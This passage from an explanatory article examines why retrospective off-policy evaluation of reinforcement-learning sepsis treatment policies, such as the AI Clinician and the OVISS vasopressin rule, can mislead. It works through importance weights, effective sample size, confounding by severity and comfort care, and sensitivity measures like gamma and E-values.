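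If the state does include severity, an untreated mild patient gets a weight of 1/0.8, or 1.25, and an untreated severe patient gets 1/0.05, or 20. The estimate is then (20 × 1.25 + 15 × 20) / 1,000, or 32.5%. But the 25 untreated severe patients account for half of the total weight, and the effective sample size is only about 94. One more death among those 25 would raise the estimate by two percentage points. Ordinary chance variation could put the estimate anywhere from about 23% to 42%, so even a researcher who recorded everything might fail to show that never treating is worse than current practice.

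Small changes to the example show how the other conditions matter. If doctors had treated every severe patient, there would be no untreated severe patients to receive the large weights, and the weighted estimate for "never treat" would be 5%, the death rate of the mild patients. The effective sample size would rise from 94 to 400, even though the estimate would be much less accurate. The formula measures only how unevenly the weights are spread among the remaining patients, so it doesn't show that a whole group is missing. A better clue is that the weights would add up to 500 instead of about 1,000.

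Collecting more records doesn't help if they omit severity. Lee, Zou and Kosorok (2026) prove in *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation* that the data determine a policy's value only if patients who look the same in the records also have the same weights. In the example, two patients who look the same may have weights of 1.25 and 20. Even if researchers knew how often doctors treat each group, they would not know how many of the 35 untreated deaths came from each. If all 35 were mild patients, never treating would lead to a death rate of 4.4%. If all 25 untreated severe patients died, along with 10 mild ones, the rate would be 51.3%. Having a million patients in the same proportions would not narrow that range.

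### Twenty-five usable patients

Real sepsis patients go through many decisions, and the weight multiplies across all of them. If a policy recommends one dose in each state and doctors choose that dose 70% of the time, they will match the policy throughout 24% of four-interval stays but only 1% of thirteen-interval stays. The long stays that match then get weights of about 100, while the short ones that match get about 4.

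Gottesman and colleagues found a more extreme version of this problem in their data. They repeatedly set aside a fifth of their 19,275 patients, or 3,855, for testing. On average, only 25 of those patients had a weight above zero under the learned policy. The researchers call this count the effective sample size, though the standard formula for that quantity would give the same number or a smaller one. The 25 had stayed for an average of 3.7 intervals, or about 15 hours, compared with 13 intervals for patients in general. So the evaluation of a policy for long, complicated illnesses depended on a few patients with unusually short records.

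They also tried the most favourable case they could construct, a policy that always picks the doctors' most common choice for each state. Evaluating it left 167 usable patients, whose stays averaged six intervals. Doctors' choices vary so much that even this policy matches few complete stays.

Developers can avoid zero weights by letting the new policy occasionally choose other doses, as the AI Clinician's team did. This keeps more patients in the calculation, but their weights can still differ enormously. *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (2020) introduced AI Clinician II and reported that it scored better than the doctors and the first AI Clinician on three evaluation methods. For one method, the developers limited each patient's weight to between 10⁻³⁰ and 10¹⁰. A patient at the upper limit counts as much as ten billion patients with a weight of 1, so the limit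 would not prevent one patient from determining the result.

To see how much the choice of method matters, Gottesman and colleagues randomly split their patients into training and test sets 50 times. Each time, they learned a policy from the training set and scored it on the test set. Rewards ranged from minus 100 to plus 100, but the unweighted forms of importance sampling gave values that were wrong by many orders of magnitude. The weighted forms gave plausible values, though the researchers warned that the errors in the unweighted estimates should reduce trust in the weighted ones.

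They also estimated values directly from a model of how patients change, without importance weights. These estimates varied less but were far too optimistic. With their discounting, a value of 50 means that nobody dies. Some of the model's estimates were around 70, which would require every patient to survive and leave intensive care in about half the usual time. The doctors' treatment had an actual value of about 30.

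Weighted doubly robust estimation combines the two approaches by starting from the model's predictions and correcting them with importance weights. Under this method, the learned policy appeared to beat the doctors, but the estimates for random treatment and no treatment were too uncertain to compare. When the researchers used weighted importance sampling without the model, the learned policy's apparent advantage disappeared and no treatment scored highest. The apparent advantage therefore depended partly on a model that predicted almost everyone would survive.

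As in the worked example, no treatment scored well because the patients who never received either drug were less ill. In theory, large weights on severely ill patients who also went untreated would correct for this, but such patients are rare, and their weights are too small when a state groups them with healthier people. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) leaves out off-policy evaluation, partly on the grounds that withholding treatment from critical patients would score misleadingly well.

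When Gottesman and colleagues regrouped the patients into different states, the learned policies changed greatly. Regrouping also affects the evaluation, because it changes the estimated probabilities of the clinicians' treatment choices and therefore every weight.

### The U-shaped mortality plot

Some researchers avoid these calculations by plotting death rates against the difference between the dose a patient received and the dose the program recommended. If the program gives good advice, patients who received about the recommended dose should die least often, and the plot should form a U with its lowest point at zero. The AI Clinician's developers presented a similar comparison.

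Gottesman and colleagues made such a plot for their learned policy, for a policy that gives every patient a random dose, and for one that never treats anybody. All three plots had the same general shape, and for vasopressors the researchers could not tell them apart.

In the no-treatment plot, the recommended dose is always zero, so the difference between the recommended and actual doses equals the dose the patient received. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so deaths rise with the difference whatever effect the drug has.

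The other two plots look similar because of how the researchers grouped the doses. They split the non-zero doses into four ranges with equal numbers of prescriptions, but a few prescriptions were very large. On a scale wide enough to show those, typical doses from the three lower ranges are all close to zero. Unless a policy recommends the top range, its advice therefore looks almost the same as no treatment on the plot. Equal-width ranges would reduce this problem, but nearly all the prescriptions would fall into the lowest few, leaving little information about the sickest patients. Gottesman and colleagues recommended avoiding such plots.

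### A simulated policy that only looked better

With real patients, researchers can show that an estimate is implausible but can't find out the true value. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) avoids this problem by simulating the patients. Each simulated patient has four vital signs (heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen and glucose) and can receive three treatments (antibiotics, vasopressors and mechanical ventilation). A patient dies if three or more vital signs are abnormal at once, and goes home when all four are normal and treatment has stopped. One patient in five has diabetes, which makes glucose fluctuate more.

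The simulated doctor knew everything about the patient and followed the best possible policy, except that 5% of the time it took a random alternative action. Oberst and Sontag recorded this doctor treating 1,000 patients, deleted glucose and diabetes from the records, and learned a new policy from the remaining data. The new policy should have been worse than the doctor's, since the doctor had used the deleted information.

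Weighted importance sampling and an estimate from the program's learned model nevertheless both scored the new policy above the doctor. When Oberst and Sontag ran the new policy on 1,000 fresh simulated patients, it did worse than the doctor. Both methods gave the same wrong ranking because they relied on the same incomplete records.

Oberst and Sontag then looked for the fault in individual cases. For each recorded patient, they used the model to estimate what would have happened under the new policy if the patient's luck had stayed the same. Their method scores each possible next state by adding a random number to the logarithm of its probability, and the patient moves to the state with the highest score. They worked out which random numbers were consistent with what had actually happened, then kept those numbers and changed the treatment. If a patient actually improved, and the new treatment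 would have made only improvement more likely, the patient also improves in the rerun. Other ways of holding a patient's luck constant fit the data equally well and can give different answers, so the method depends on an assumption that nobody can test.

For about 10% of the patients, the model predicted that a patient who had died would probably have lived under the new policy. Oberst and Sontag restored the missing glucose readings for one of these patients, as a doctor might by reading the full chart. The policy would have stopped all treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. In the records, patients often went home after treatment stopped with the three visible signs normal. Their doctors had also checked their glucose, but the program's data didn't include it, so the program treated stopping treatment as a way to get patients discharged.

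### When random doses beat doctors

Oberst and Sontag built their simulation so that the new policy would be bad. In *Position*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) tested how often something similar happens with real sepsis data. They studied dynamic treatment regimes, rules that adjust a patient's treatment over time. They ran 17,550 evaluations, covering ten policies, nine measures, three reward schemes and 13 patient groups, with five random starts. Four of the policies came from reinforcement learning and one from training a network to imitate doctors. The other five were naive rules, such as giving everyone a random dose.

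One of the reward schemes used NEWS2, a score that hospitals use to spot patients who are getting worse. Each interval subtracted more reward the sicker the patient was, and death subtracted one further point, so a total closer to zero is better. The doctors' own total was −4.39. Some of the estimates for the other policies were:

| Policy | Weighted importance sampling | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|
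| Random doses | −3.84 | −0.35 |
| No drugs | −4.58 | −1.55 |
| Highest dose for everyone | −4.62 | −0.19 |
| Imitation of doctors | −4.22 | −0.36 |
| Deep Q-learning | −3.79 | −0.14 |
| Conservative Q-learning | −4.10 | −0.71 |

Random doses scored higher than the doctors under weighted importance sampling, and nearly as high as the best learned policy in the table. The doubly robust estimates are even harder to believe. All six policies score far above the doctors, and one of the best is to give every patient the maximum dose of everything. The imitation policy is a useful check because a program that copies doctors should score about as well as they do. It roughly does under weighted importance sampling, but not under the doubly robust estimate.

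In theory, a doubly robust estimate is reliable if either its model of rewards or its model of doctors is accurate. Luo and colleagues found substantial errors in both. In importance sampling, errors in the estimated probability of a doctor's choice matter most when that probability is small, because the weight is calculated by dividing by it. Their model of doctors tended to be least accurate in those cases. In the worked example, suppose researchers estimated that doctors leave 2.5% of severe patients untreated, when the true figure is 5%. Each of the 25 untreated patients would get a weight of 40 instead of 20, and the weighted estimate for "never treat" would rise from 32.5% to 41.7%. Luo and colleagues tried recalibrating the estimated probabilities, a standard correction for overconfident models, but this made the largest weights even larger.

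*Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (Spear, Pope and Sebire, 2026) applies a check common in medical statistics but rare in this field. If the clinicians' probabilities are right, weighting each patient by one over the probability of the treatment received should make the treatment groups look alike. In the worked example, the 100 treated mild patients get weights of 5, so they count as 500, and the 475 treated severe patients also count as 500. The untreated group balances in the same way. Any remaining difference would mean that the probabilities are wrong, but balance on the recorded measurements can't prove that nothing is missing.

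Spear and colleagues ran this check on the usual sepsis set-up, with 25 dose combinations and up to 18 intervals. By the fourth interval, the spread of values already differed wildly between the weighted groups. They concluded that either the probabilities are wrong or the check is too noisy to use over so many decisions. Either way, they wrote, nobody can conclude that the existing studies are statistically robust.

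Luo and colleagues saw signs that reinforcement learning might still help particular patients. In patients whose warning scores fluctuated but fell quickly, conservative Q-learning scored −1.90 by weighted importance sampling, compared with −3.41 for the doctors and −3.01 for the imitation policy. However, they grouped patients by how their scores changed during treatment, which no doctor could know in advance. They suggested that later studies could group patients by their condition at the start.

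### Time steps and the order of events

Jeter and colleagues had criticized the AI Clinician's four-hour blocks for hiding rapid changes in blood pressure. Sun and Tang tested the choice of block length by preparing the same 18,377 intensive-care stays in blocks of one, two, four and eight hours. They gave 100 points for survival and none for death, so a policy's value can be read as a survival percentage, and the doctors' policy had a value of 94.09.

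Shorter time blocks describe the patient in more detail, but they also create more decisions on which a policy can disagree with doctors. On Sun and Tang's validation data, the effective sample size reached more than 350 with eight-hour blocks but only about 80 with one-hour blocks. They also found that estimated survival was close to 100% for the policies with the smallest effective sample sizes and fell as that size rose.

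We would expect that pattern from chance and selection. About 94% of these patients survived, so a random group of ten has a better than even chance of containing no deaths. A search through many candidate policies will find some whose weight happens to fall on a few survivors. One policy in the final tests had an estimated survival of 96.9%, among the highest in the study, but its effective sample size was 2.2.

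Sun and Tang guarded against this by requiring a minimum effective sample size before choosing the policy with the highest estimate, though they set the minimums by hand. A typical policy chosen this way with four-hour blocks had an estimated survival of 94.9% and an effective sample size of 162. The confidence interval, 92.5% to 96.7%, includes the doctors' result. Sun and Tang concluded that policies learned from one-hour and two-hour blocks were the best and most stable overall, but the differences are small compared with the uncertainty.

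Blocks can also scramble the order of events, as when a block's average blood pressure includes readings from after a drug took effect. Sun and Tang avoided this by pairing each block's measurements with the treatment in the next block. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, showed that this shift can cause the opposite problem. Suppose that in a block from noon to 4 p.m., a patient's glucose jumps at 1 p.m. and a nurse increases the insulin at 2 p.m. In the shifted data, the insulin increase appears to be a response to the morning's normal glucose, and the jump appears to come afterward. In intensive-care records from MIMIC-IV, they found that blocks reversed the order in more than 70% of such pairs.

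Frost and colleagues then tested the consequences on 30 virtual patients with type 1 diabetes, using a simulator that American regulators accept in place of some animal studies. One program simulated a clinician who made decisions at irregular intervals. They trained other programs on its records, either unaltered or divided into blocks of time, and tested them on the virtual patients. Every program trained on four-hour blocks did worse than the simulated clinician. But a retrospective evaluation that used the blocked data to predict rewards, without importance weights, had forecast returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the programs achieved. A hospital that relied on this forecast could start a trial of a program that gives worse care than its own staff.

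### What records can still be used for

Frost and colleagues also provide some of the best evidence in favour of retrospective evaluation. On the unaltered data, the same method predicted the programs' results fairly accurately. The clinician was itself a program, so the records weren't missing anything like a doctor's bedside impressions, and the gaps between decisions were random rather than shorter for sicker patients. Still, the result shows that off-policy evaluation can work when the data match the conditions under which the policy will be used.

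Adding judgements about what would have happened under treatments the clinician did not choose can also help. *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation* (2023) tested this on 1,000 simulated sepsis patients. With perfect judgements, the effective sample size was 994, and the method ranked policies almost exactly in their true order. Real doctors would make mistakes, so these results are an upper limit on the method's performance.

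Despite their criticism, Gottesman and colleagues called hospital records "a gold mine of information" and thought it would be unethical not to use them. They argued that researchers should stick to treatments doctors already give and to policies close to current practice. A program could then help doctors copy their colleagues' best decisions, or suggest small changes worth studying further. It could also offer several reasonable doses and let the doctor choose, which would keep more patients in the evaluation.

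The worked example supports this advice. Suppose the new policy treats every severe patient and otherwise follows current practice. Only 25 patients drop out, the remaining weights are close to 1, and the effective sample size is about 974. If the records include severity, the policy's estimated death rate is correct, at 22.5%. That is only half a percentage point better than current practice, far less than the improvements that made the sepsis programs famous.

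Gottesman and colleagues saw such results as a way to choose what to investigate next, but few research teams have followed up. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 healthcare studies of offline reinforcement learning published between 2016 and 2026. Three had tested their policies prospectively in people, two had used simulators, and the other 45 relied entirely on historical data.

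## Policies that withhold treatment from the sickest patients

Some policies learned from hospital records leaned toward leaving sepsis untreated, though nobody proposed doing that, however well it scored. Gottesman and colleagues noticed that their policy tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with very high SOFA scores, whose organs were failing. The policy that Jeter and colleagues learned recommended no treatment during hours of low blood pressure.

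A program can learn to advise against treating the sickest patients for two reasons. Its records may contain too few untreated patients to show how badly they do, or they may contain enough but omit why doctors withheld treatment. More records of the same kind would help only with the first problem, so researchers need to know which one they have.

### Picking the luckiest dose

Gottesman and colleagues blamed a shortage of records. Doctors treat most patients with very high SOFA scores aggressively, and many of those patients die anyway. The program's data therefore include many deaths after the usual treatment but almost no cases where doctors withheld it, so the program can rate an option that doctors have rarely or never tried as better.

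Q-learning starts with some value for every action and corrects it only when that action appears in the data, so the value of an action doctors have never tried can depend on an arbitrary starting number. Suppose all the values start at zero, the reward is +100 for survival and −100 for death, and 60% of a group of patients die on the usual treatment. The usual treatment ends up with a value of about −20, while the untried action stays at zero, so the program selects the untried action.

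Having too few records can mislead the program just as badly. Suppose 40% of severely ill patients die on the usual treatment, and 60% would die on any of ten unusual dose combinations. The records contain hundreds of patients on the usual treatment, so the program estimates their survival at close to 60%, but they contain only two patients on each unusual combination. The chance that both survive is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. The chance that this happens for at least one of the ten combinations is 1 − 0.84^10, or 82.5%, and the program then recommends a harmful combination because its record is perfect. The error comes from choosing the highest of the ten estimates, even though each is right on average.

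The AI Clinician's developers required at least five records of a transition, but in the example, five patients per combination would be too few. A harmful combination looks better than the usual treatment if at least four of its five patients survive, which happens 8.7% of the time. With ten harmful combinations, the chance that at least one looks better is 60%. If each of the ten had 50 patients, that chance would fall to about 1.4%.

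In *Trajectory Inspection*, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) re-created the AI Clinician from its developers' code and found a real case. In one patient state, most measurements were close to normal. The doctors' most common choice there was 30 ml of fluid, about enough to keep a drip line open, and no vasopressor. The program recommended 848 ml and a vasopressor. Doctors had chosen that combination only six times out of 632, and all six patients survived. Of the 161 patients who received the common treatment, 148 survived and 13 died. If the aggressive treatment were only as good as the common one, all six patients would still survive about 60% of the time, so their survival is hardly evidence for the aggressive treatment.

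One patient in that state was a woman recovering well from heart bypass surgery. Her doctors had greatly reduced or stopped both treatments. The program would have restarted them at larger doses, which Ji and colleagues thought would probably have increased her risk of fluid on the lungs.

In her case the program recommended too much treatment rather than too little. A shortage of records biases the program towards whatever doctors seldom do, which means withholding treatment from the sickest patients and treating recovering patients aggressively. Ji and colleagues examined the 100 states in which doctors had chosen the program's recommendation least often. The recommended treatment had an average of 6.4 records per state, compared with 154.5 for the doctors' most common choice. That choice included no vasopressor in 99 of these states, but the program recommended one in 87. The shortage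 of records may partly explain why the AI Clinician recommended vasopressors more than doctors used them, since hidden differences in severity could not easily account for it.

### How neural networks fill the gaps

A neural network calculates a value for any combination of patient and dose, including those missing from its training data, whereas a table of values can leave them blank. Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021) warn in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* that such networks tend to overestimate the value of actions that are rare in or absent from their training data. For example, a network might learn from thousands of mildly ill patients that low doses are associated with survival, and extend the pattern to severely ill patients because no records contradict it.

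If Q-learning overestimates the value of one dose, it can also overestimate the values of the actions that lead to that dose. A program that learns from a fixed record cannot correct this error by trying the dose, though conservative learning methods try to compensate by lowering the values of actions that are rare in the record.

Liu, Greenstein and colleagues used a table instead, with 200 patient states and 30 dose combinations. They repeated the learning on 100 random resamples of their patients to see how much each value varied. Their program could then show doctors a range of doses that it couldn't distinguish from the best one, and mark the doses for which it had no records. This is more useful than a single recommendation, but they acknowledge that their method can't detect coincidences already present in the original data. If only two patients received a dose and both survived, every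 resample that includes either of them shows 100% survival for that dose.

### Do doctors' choices vary enough?

A larger dataset helps only if doctors treated similar patients differently and the difference affected what happened next. Park, Sivaraman and Perer (2024), in *How Consistent Are Clinicians?*, tested this with hourly records of 33,779 patients from MIMIC-IV and a second, multi-hospital database. They trained 81 models to predict how a patient's severity scores, including SOFA, would change over the next 6, 12 or 18 hours. Some models received the doses that doctors gave during those hours. Others received the average dose in place of each actual dose, which removed the information about how treatment differed between patients.

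Including the doses as inputs barely improved the predictions. Giving the trained models false doses, either zeros or doses shuffled between patients, also changed the typical error by no more than 0.1 standard deviations of the severity score.

Park and colleagues could not predict doctors' doses well from the patients' condition, especially for fluids, so doctors were not all treating similar patients the same way. Yet the models could not connect this variation in doses to later changes in severity. Park and colleagues suggest that many doses may have similar effects, or that chance and unrecorded differences between patients matter more. They also allow that their models may have failed to use the doses properly. Confounding by severity could also have hidden a real benefit.

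Most of the recorded doses were ones that a sensible doctor might choose, so these results don't mean that treatment is useless. They suggest that the differences in value between those doses are small compared with the noise. The smaller the real differences are, the more likely the highest estimate is a fluke.

### When doctors stop treatment for a different reason

Doctors sometimes deliberately withhold treatment from very ill patients. If a patient has little chance of recovering, the doctors and family may agree to switch to comfort care, which aims to relieve suffering rather than prolong life. Staff may then stop vasopressors even though the patient's blood pressure is low.

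Doctors at the Boston hospital that supplies the MIMIC data commonly stop trying to cure patients who are dying. Siddiqui, Bouhassira and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the Role of Race in End-of-Life Care*, studied 1,259 of its intensive-care patients who died in 2019 and 2020. About 70% had an order for comfort measures only. Ramazzotti, Clardy and colleagues (2019), in *Withholding or withdrawing invasive interventions may not accelerate time to death*, studied 6,436 patients in MIMIC-III who died within 30 days of entering intensive care. Fewer than 1% died after a failed attempt at resuscitation, which suggests that most died after doctors had stopped trying to cure them. However, about half of the patients in the 2023 study were still receiving vasopressors when they died.

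Ren and Liao (2026), in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, argue that a program can mistake these withdrawals for good treatment and copy them, which they call toxic mimicry. The following example uses invented numbers to show how this could happen. Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen, and guidelines recommend using it to guide treatment.

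| | High lactate | Very high lactate |
|---|---|---|
| Patients on full treatment (average dose) | 95 (8 units) | 60 (10 units) |
| Patients on comfort care (average dose) | 5 (0 units) | 40 (0 units) |
| Average dose for all 100 patients | 7.6 units | 6 units |

Doctors who are still trying to save the patient increase the dose from 8 to 10 units as lactate rises. But a program that imitates doctors by minimizing squared error predicts the average dose for patients who look alike in its data. If the data don't show who is on comfort care, that average includes those patients, and the program learns to lower the dose from 7.6 to 6 units as lactate rises.

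Ren and Liao trained two programs on MIMIC-III. MedDT imitates doctors' doses, using the patient's measurements and the doses already given. HCT-RL, their own design, combines imitation with a conservative form of Q-learning and is not given previous doses. They compared the programs on two standard measures, the error in predicting doctors' doses and an off-policy estimate of value. They then audited both programs by setting every test patient's lactate readings to each of 15 levels in turn, leaving the other measurements unchanged, and recording the average treatment recommended at each level.

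| | MedDT | HCT-RL |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error (lower is better) | 0.0098 | 0.0742 |
| Estimated value (higher is better) | 65.29 | 63.43 |
| Rank correlation between lactate and treatment | −0.67 | +1.00 |

MedDT did better than HCT-RL on both standard measures but recommended less treatment as lactate rose. Its recommendations fell to about 15% below their starting level at moderate to high lactate, then partly recovered at extreme levels. HCT-RL recommended more treatment with each step up in lactate, for a total increase of about 10%.

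In another audit, Ren and Liao edited patient data to lower blood pressure, either alone or together with a faster heart rate and higher lactate. A patient with all three problems is in more danger and should get more vasopressor. HCT-RL recommended more for these patients. MedDT recommended almost the same dose in both cases on MIMIC-III, and on MIMIC-IV it recommended less for the patients with all three problems.

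These audits measure agreement with treatment guidelines, not survival. Ren and Liao describe them as a safety screen and say that a program that passes would still need testing in patients. The lactate audit used one training run of each program. It also combined fluid and vasopressor into a single number, so it can't show which of the two MedDT reduced.

Ren and Liao also did not test whether comfort care was the cause, since they did not compare results with and without comfort-care patients. They say they prepared their data the same way as the AI Clinician's developers, who had tried to exclude such patients. Some of the audited lactate levels were five standard deviations above average, with the patient's other measurements unchanged. Few real patients look like that, so MedDT may simply have extrapolated badly.

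It is also unclear which part of HCT-RL's design made the difference. Ren and Liao credit, among other things, a weighting scheme meant to reduce the influence of palliative withdrawals. The scheme weights each recorded dose by the inverse of its estimated probability, so unusual doses count for more. If doctors seldom stop treatment in patients with certain measurements, the scheme would increase the influence of the cases where they did.

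### Recovering the reason from the records

Ren and Liao write that the historical data contain no labels showing the goal of care. The measurements that sepsis programs usually receive do lack such labels, but the databases MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV both have a chart entry that can read "Comfort measures only", according to reprodicu's *Code Status*, a guide to extracting such data. *Code Status Transitions of Patients with Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* extracted the dates and times of similar entries from MIMIC-IV for patients with bleeding around the brain. So researchers could remove some comfort-care patients, or include the change of goal in the patient's state.

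The AI Clinician's developers used an indirect rule instead. They excluded patients who had received vasopressors, were off them when data collection ended, and died within the next 24 hours. The rule does not catch decisions that doctors made later. Ji and colleagues describe a man who was hospitalized after collapsing and had pneumonia and advanced lung cancer. Twelve days after his data ended, he, his family and his doctors chose comfort care, and he died soon afterwards. In the program's data, his death counts against the fluid and vasopressor doses he received in his first few days. The program's model also predicted, in all five simulations, that he would have survived under the program's policy, although neither treatment could have cured his cancer.

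Comfort care is mainly a problem for programs that imitate doctors. Patients whose treatment was stopped for comfort care nearly always died, so a program that maximizes survival would be unlikely to copy that decision. The greater danger for such a program comes from patients who went untreated because they were less ill, as in the worked example of 1,000 patients.

The sickest patients can mislead a program that groups patients too coarsely, even when the records include severity. Liu, Greenstein and colleagues found states that mixed patients in septic shock, the most severe form of sepsis, with patients who were not. Doctors gave the two groups very different doses of vasopressor, but the program treated them as the same. When the researchers regrouped patients by the measurements most closely related to treatment and outcome, the doses within each state became more alike. Other researchers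 can check existing data for states in which doctors treat two recognizable groups differently, since such a state leaves out something the doctors were using.

### How much hidden influence a conclusion can survive

When researchers suspect a hidden reason but can't recover it, they can still ask how strong it would have to be to overturn their conclusion. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2019) measures that strength with a number called Γ (gamma).

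Two patients with identical records may still differ in unrecorded ways that affect whether a doctor gives them a drug. Γ is the largest factor by which their odds of getting the drug can differ as a result. If Γ is 1, nothing unrecorded affects the decision. If Γ is 4, one patient could have a two-in-three chance of getting the drug (odds of 2 to 1) and the other a one-in-three chance (odds of 1 to 2).

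For a given Γ, the method calculates limits on how good or bad the new policy could be. Researchers then raise Γ until the ranges for two policies overlap and they can no longer tell which is better. Namkoong and colleagues tested this on Oberst and Sontag's simulated sepsis patients, comparing a policy that gives antibiotics at the start with one that does not. They let a hidden factor influence the first decision with a strength of 5. The method could show that antibiotics were better up to a Γ of 5.6, while a cruder method, which multiplies or divides each patient's reward by Γ, failed at 1.75.

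The method can also expose a false conclusion. In a simulation of language therapy for children with autism, ordinary off-policy evaluation favoured the worse of two treatment plans. With Γ set to 2, the strength of hidden influence used in the simulation, the limits showed that this influence could account for the plan's entire apparent advantage.

Those examples assume that hidden factors affect only one decision. If they affect every decision, even a weak influence can make the estimate badly wrong. Suppose a drug has no effect and half of the patients will recover. At each interval, doctors give the drug to 52.3% of the patients who will recover and 47.7% of those who won't, which corresponds to a Γ of 1.2. After thirteen intervals, about 77% of the patients who got the drug every time recover, compared with 23% of those who never got it. The true recovery rate is 50% under both a policy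 of always giving the drug and a policy of never giving it.

Namkoong and colleagues' method handles one confounded decision at a known time, but they left the case of two to five unsolved. Assuming a single confounded decision is reasonable for antibiotics on arrival, if doctors follow a standard protocol afterwards, but not for comfort care, which starts at a different time for each patient and affects every later dose. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) derives the tightest limits that a similar assumption allows, but notes that learning over long sequences of decisions needs different techniques.

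Researchers also have to choose Γ themselves, since they can't tell from the records how much doctors relied on things nobody wrote down. Namkoong and colleagues recommend asking the doctors. If the limits are still wide at a plausible Γ, *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises against trusting the evaluation without additional data that resolve the confounding.

### More data on the action, or data on the reason

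When a program recommends withholding treatment from a very ill patient, researchers can start by counting how many similar patients went without it. If there are only a handful, the program needs more data on that action, perhaps from hospitals where doctors treat such patients differently. Until those data exist, Gottesman and colleagues advise limiting the program to decisions with enough records to judge.

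If there are many such patients, researchers need to find out why doctors withheld treatment. They can read a sample of the clinical notes, as Ji and colleagues did, and add what they learn to the program's description of the patient's state. Keeping the program close to current practice helps little, because it will also copy decisions that doctors made for reasons missing from its data.

Few severely ill patients go without vasopressors, and those who do are likely to be unusual, either because they are dying or because they are in better condition than their measurements suggest. Finding another hundred of them would give a more precise estimate, but only for the kind of patient whom doctors already choose not to treat. A randomized trial would avoid both problems, since it can enrol enough patients for each treatment and assign treatments at random. No ethical trial could withhold vasopressors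 from patients in shock just to check a program's advice, but a trial can compare doses or starting times that doctors disagree about.

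## The 2025 rule for starting vasopressin

Doctors disagree about when to start vasopressin, a hormone also used as a vasopressor drug, in septic shock. They begin with another vasopressor, norepinephrine. International guidelines suggest adding vasopressin if blood pressure stays too low, but they don't specify the norepinephrine dose at which to add it. Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, used reinforcement learning to look for a better rule. Their study, called OVISS, was published in JAMA and avoided several weaknesses that critics had found in the AI Clinician. It found fewer deaths among patients whose care matched the rule. A large randomized trial has since compared earlier with later vasopressin and found no significant difference in survival.

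### One decision an hour

The AI Clinician chose among 25 combinations of doses every four hours. The OVISS program decides each hour whether to start vasopressin in a patient already on norepinephrine. Because it has only two options, the patient records are more likely to contain enough examples of each. Hourly blocks also blur fewer of the rapid changes in blood pressure that worried Jeter and colleagues.

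Kalimouttou and colleagues developed the rule on 3,608 patients from five Californian hospitals, 908 of whom had received vasopressin. They described each hour with 14 measurements, plus fixed details such as age and chronic illness, and followed patients for up to 120 hours. They then tested the rule on 628 other patients from the same hospitals and on 10,217 patients from 227 hospitals elsewhere in the United States.

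The reward combined death in hospital with hourly changes in lactate, mean arterial pressure, the SOFA score and the norepinephrine dose. The last four are surrogate measures, which doctors follow mainly because they indicate how a patient is likely to fare. These measures give the program feedback every hour. The discount factor was 0.99 per hour, so a reward a day away counts for 79% of its full amount.

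### Vasopressin for almost everyone

Under the rule, most of the external patients would have received vasopressin. The table compares the rule with what clinicians did. All rows except the first show medians.

| | Clinicians | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Hours since shock began | 5 | 4 |
| Norepinephrine dose (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| SOFA score | 9 | 7 |
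| Lactate (mmol/L) | 3.6 | 2.5 |

The rule differs from clinicians' practice most in how many patients get vasopressin. At least 5,698 patients who never received it would have under the rule. The rule's typical start is only an hour earlier than the clinicians', and in the MIMIC-IV patients it is an hour later. Of the 2,362 patients for whom the rule recommended vasopressin and clinicians gave it at some point, only 338 (14%) started in the hour the rule advised.

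Kalimouttou and colleagues evaluated the rule in two ways. The first, weighted importance sampling, gives more weight to patients whose doctors acted as the rule would have. By this method, the rule scored 31 points higher than the clinicians, with a confidence interval from 15 to 52. Among the 628 patients from the original hospitals, the gain was 15 points, but the interval ran from −48 to 129, so we can't tell from those patients whether the rule is better or worse than practice.

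Two groups of patients received care that matched the rule in every hour. The first group, 338 patients, started vasopressin in the hour the rule recommended. The second group never received the drug and the rule never recommended it for them. This group has at most 1,333 patients, the number of external patients for whom the rule never recommended vasopressin. Together the two groups make up no more than about 16% of the external patients, so even this large study has limited direct evidence on what happens when doctors follow the rule throughout.

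In the second evaluation, the researchers recorded whether the doctor's action matched the rule in each hour and compared the odds of death, adjusting for recorded differences between patients. The odds were 19% lower when the action matched (adjusted odds ratio 0.81, 95% interval 0.73 to 0.91). About 41% of the external patients died in hospital. Applying the ratio to that figure gives about 36%, or five fewer deaths per 100 patients, but this conversion is rough because the ratio comes from an hour-by-hour model.

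The medical press quickly reported the association as an effect. CHEST Physician ran the headline *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*. Natalie Achamallah, an intensive-care doctor quoted in the article, was more careful about the program itself. She said OVISS does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

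### How strong a hidden factor would have to be

Kalimouttou and colleagues calculated an E-value to measure how vulnerable the association is to confounding. The E-value is the minimum strength with which a hidden factor would have to be linked to both the treatment and the outcome to explain the whole association. It serves much the same purpose as the Γ of Namkoong and colleagues.

The calculation starts from a risk ratio, written so that it is above 1. For a common outcome such as death in septic shock, statisticians often approximate the risk ratio by the square root of the odds ratio. Here 1/0.81 is 1.23, and its square root is 1.11. Then

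E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)) = 1.11 + √(1.11 × 0.11) = 1.46

which agrees with the published value. The same sum for the weaker end of the confidence interval, 0.91, gives 1.27. A hidden factor of that strength could be enough to make the result statistically insignificant.

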